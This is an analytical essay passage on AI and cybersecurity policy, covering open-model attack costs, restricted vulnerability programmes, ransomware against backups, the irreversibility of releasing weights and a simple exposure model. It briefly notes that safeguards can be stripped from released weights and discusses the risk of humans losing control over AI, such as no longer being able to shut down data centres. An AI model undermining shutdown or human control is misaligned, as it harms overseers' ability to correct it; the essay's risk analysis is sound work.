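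Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that can stop one such attack can help stop millions. Open models are also cheap. AISI estimates that one long simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open Chinese model, though DeepSeek's model got less far. Low prices help a poor hospital and a poor criminal equally, so the result depends on which of them can act on what the model finds.

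The count of 10,000 flaws found through Glasswing cannot show who benefited, because it doesn't measure fixes installed or attacks prevented. Comparing break-ins at organizations inside these programmes with those at similar organizations outside would be better evidence, and so would measuring how long the fixes took to reach small hospitals, schools and local governments. If the outsiders fared nearly as well, restricted access would look like a sensible way to use the buffer, but if they fared much worse, the officials and companies that choose the partners would be deciding who stays vulnerable.

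### Whether losses can be reversed

After most cyberattacks, an organization can restore its files and carry on. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now try to prevent this by deleting backups and disabling the systems that manage logins and servers, so that the victim must pay the ransom or rebuild. He recommends keeping backups separate from the main network, in storage that nobody can alter. Such backups let an organization recover its files, but they don't help with secrets that have already been stolen.

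The spread of AI models is harder to reverse. A company can restrict or withdraw a closed model, but AISI points out that once the company releases a model's weights, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards. A developer who keeps a model closed can still release it later, but can't undo the release. This is a good reason to be cautious about the first open release of a dangerous ability. But while developers wait, organizations without access stay exposed, and some of their losses may be permanent too.

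Whether losses are reversible also determines which figure in the model matters. Average exposure over several years is a fair guide to the harm if people can recover from their losses, but peak exposure matters more if one loss could be permanent. With a new danger every four months and half of the exposure repaired each month, the average is 0.36, but exposure jumps to about 1.07 whenever a new danger appears. Faster repairs bring exposure down sooner after each peak but do not prevent the peaks.

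Preparation can lower the peaks. If defenders started work on each danger four months before attackers acquired the capability, and repaired at the same speed, only a sixteenth of the exposure would remain by the time attackers had it. At the slower rate, where halving the exposure takes a year, about four fifths would remain. This is why people who fear an irreversible loss care so much about what happens before a capability spreads, and why a good record of repairing damage afterwards does not reassure them.

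Institutions could test some of this now. A hospital or ministry could switch off its AI tools for a day and see whether the staff could still do the work, or rebuild its systems from backups and time how long that takes. Repeating these tests regularly would show whether dependence was becoming harder to undo.

Nobody can safely run the same test for a loss of control over AI. People would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether they could still shut down the data centres and run the power grid without the AI's help. Even with that evidence, they might disagree about what chance of permanently losing control is acceptable. Someone who expects fast repairs and widely shared defences could still want to delay the most capable systems because a single failure might be permanent.
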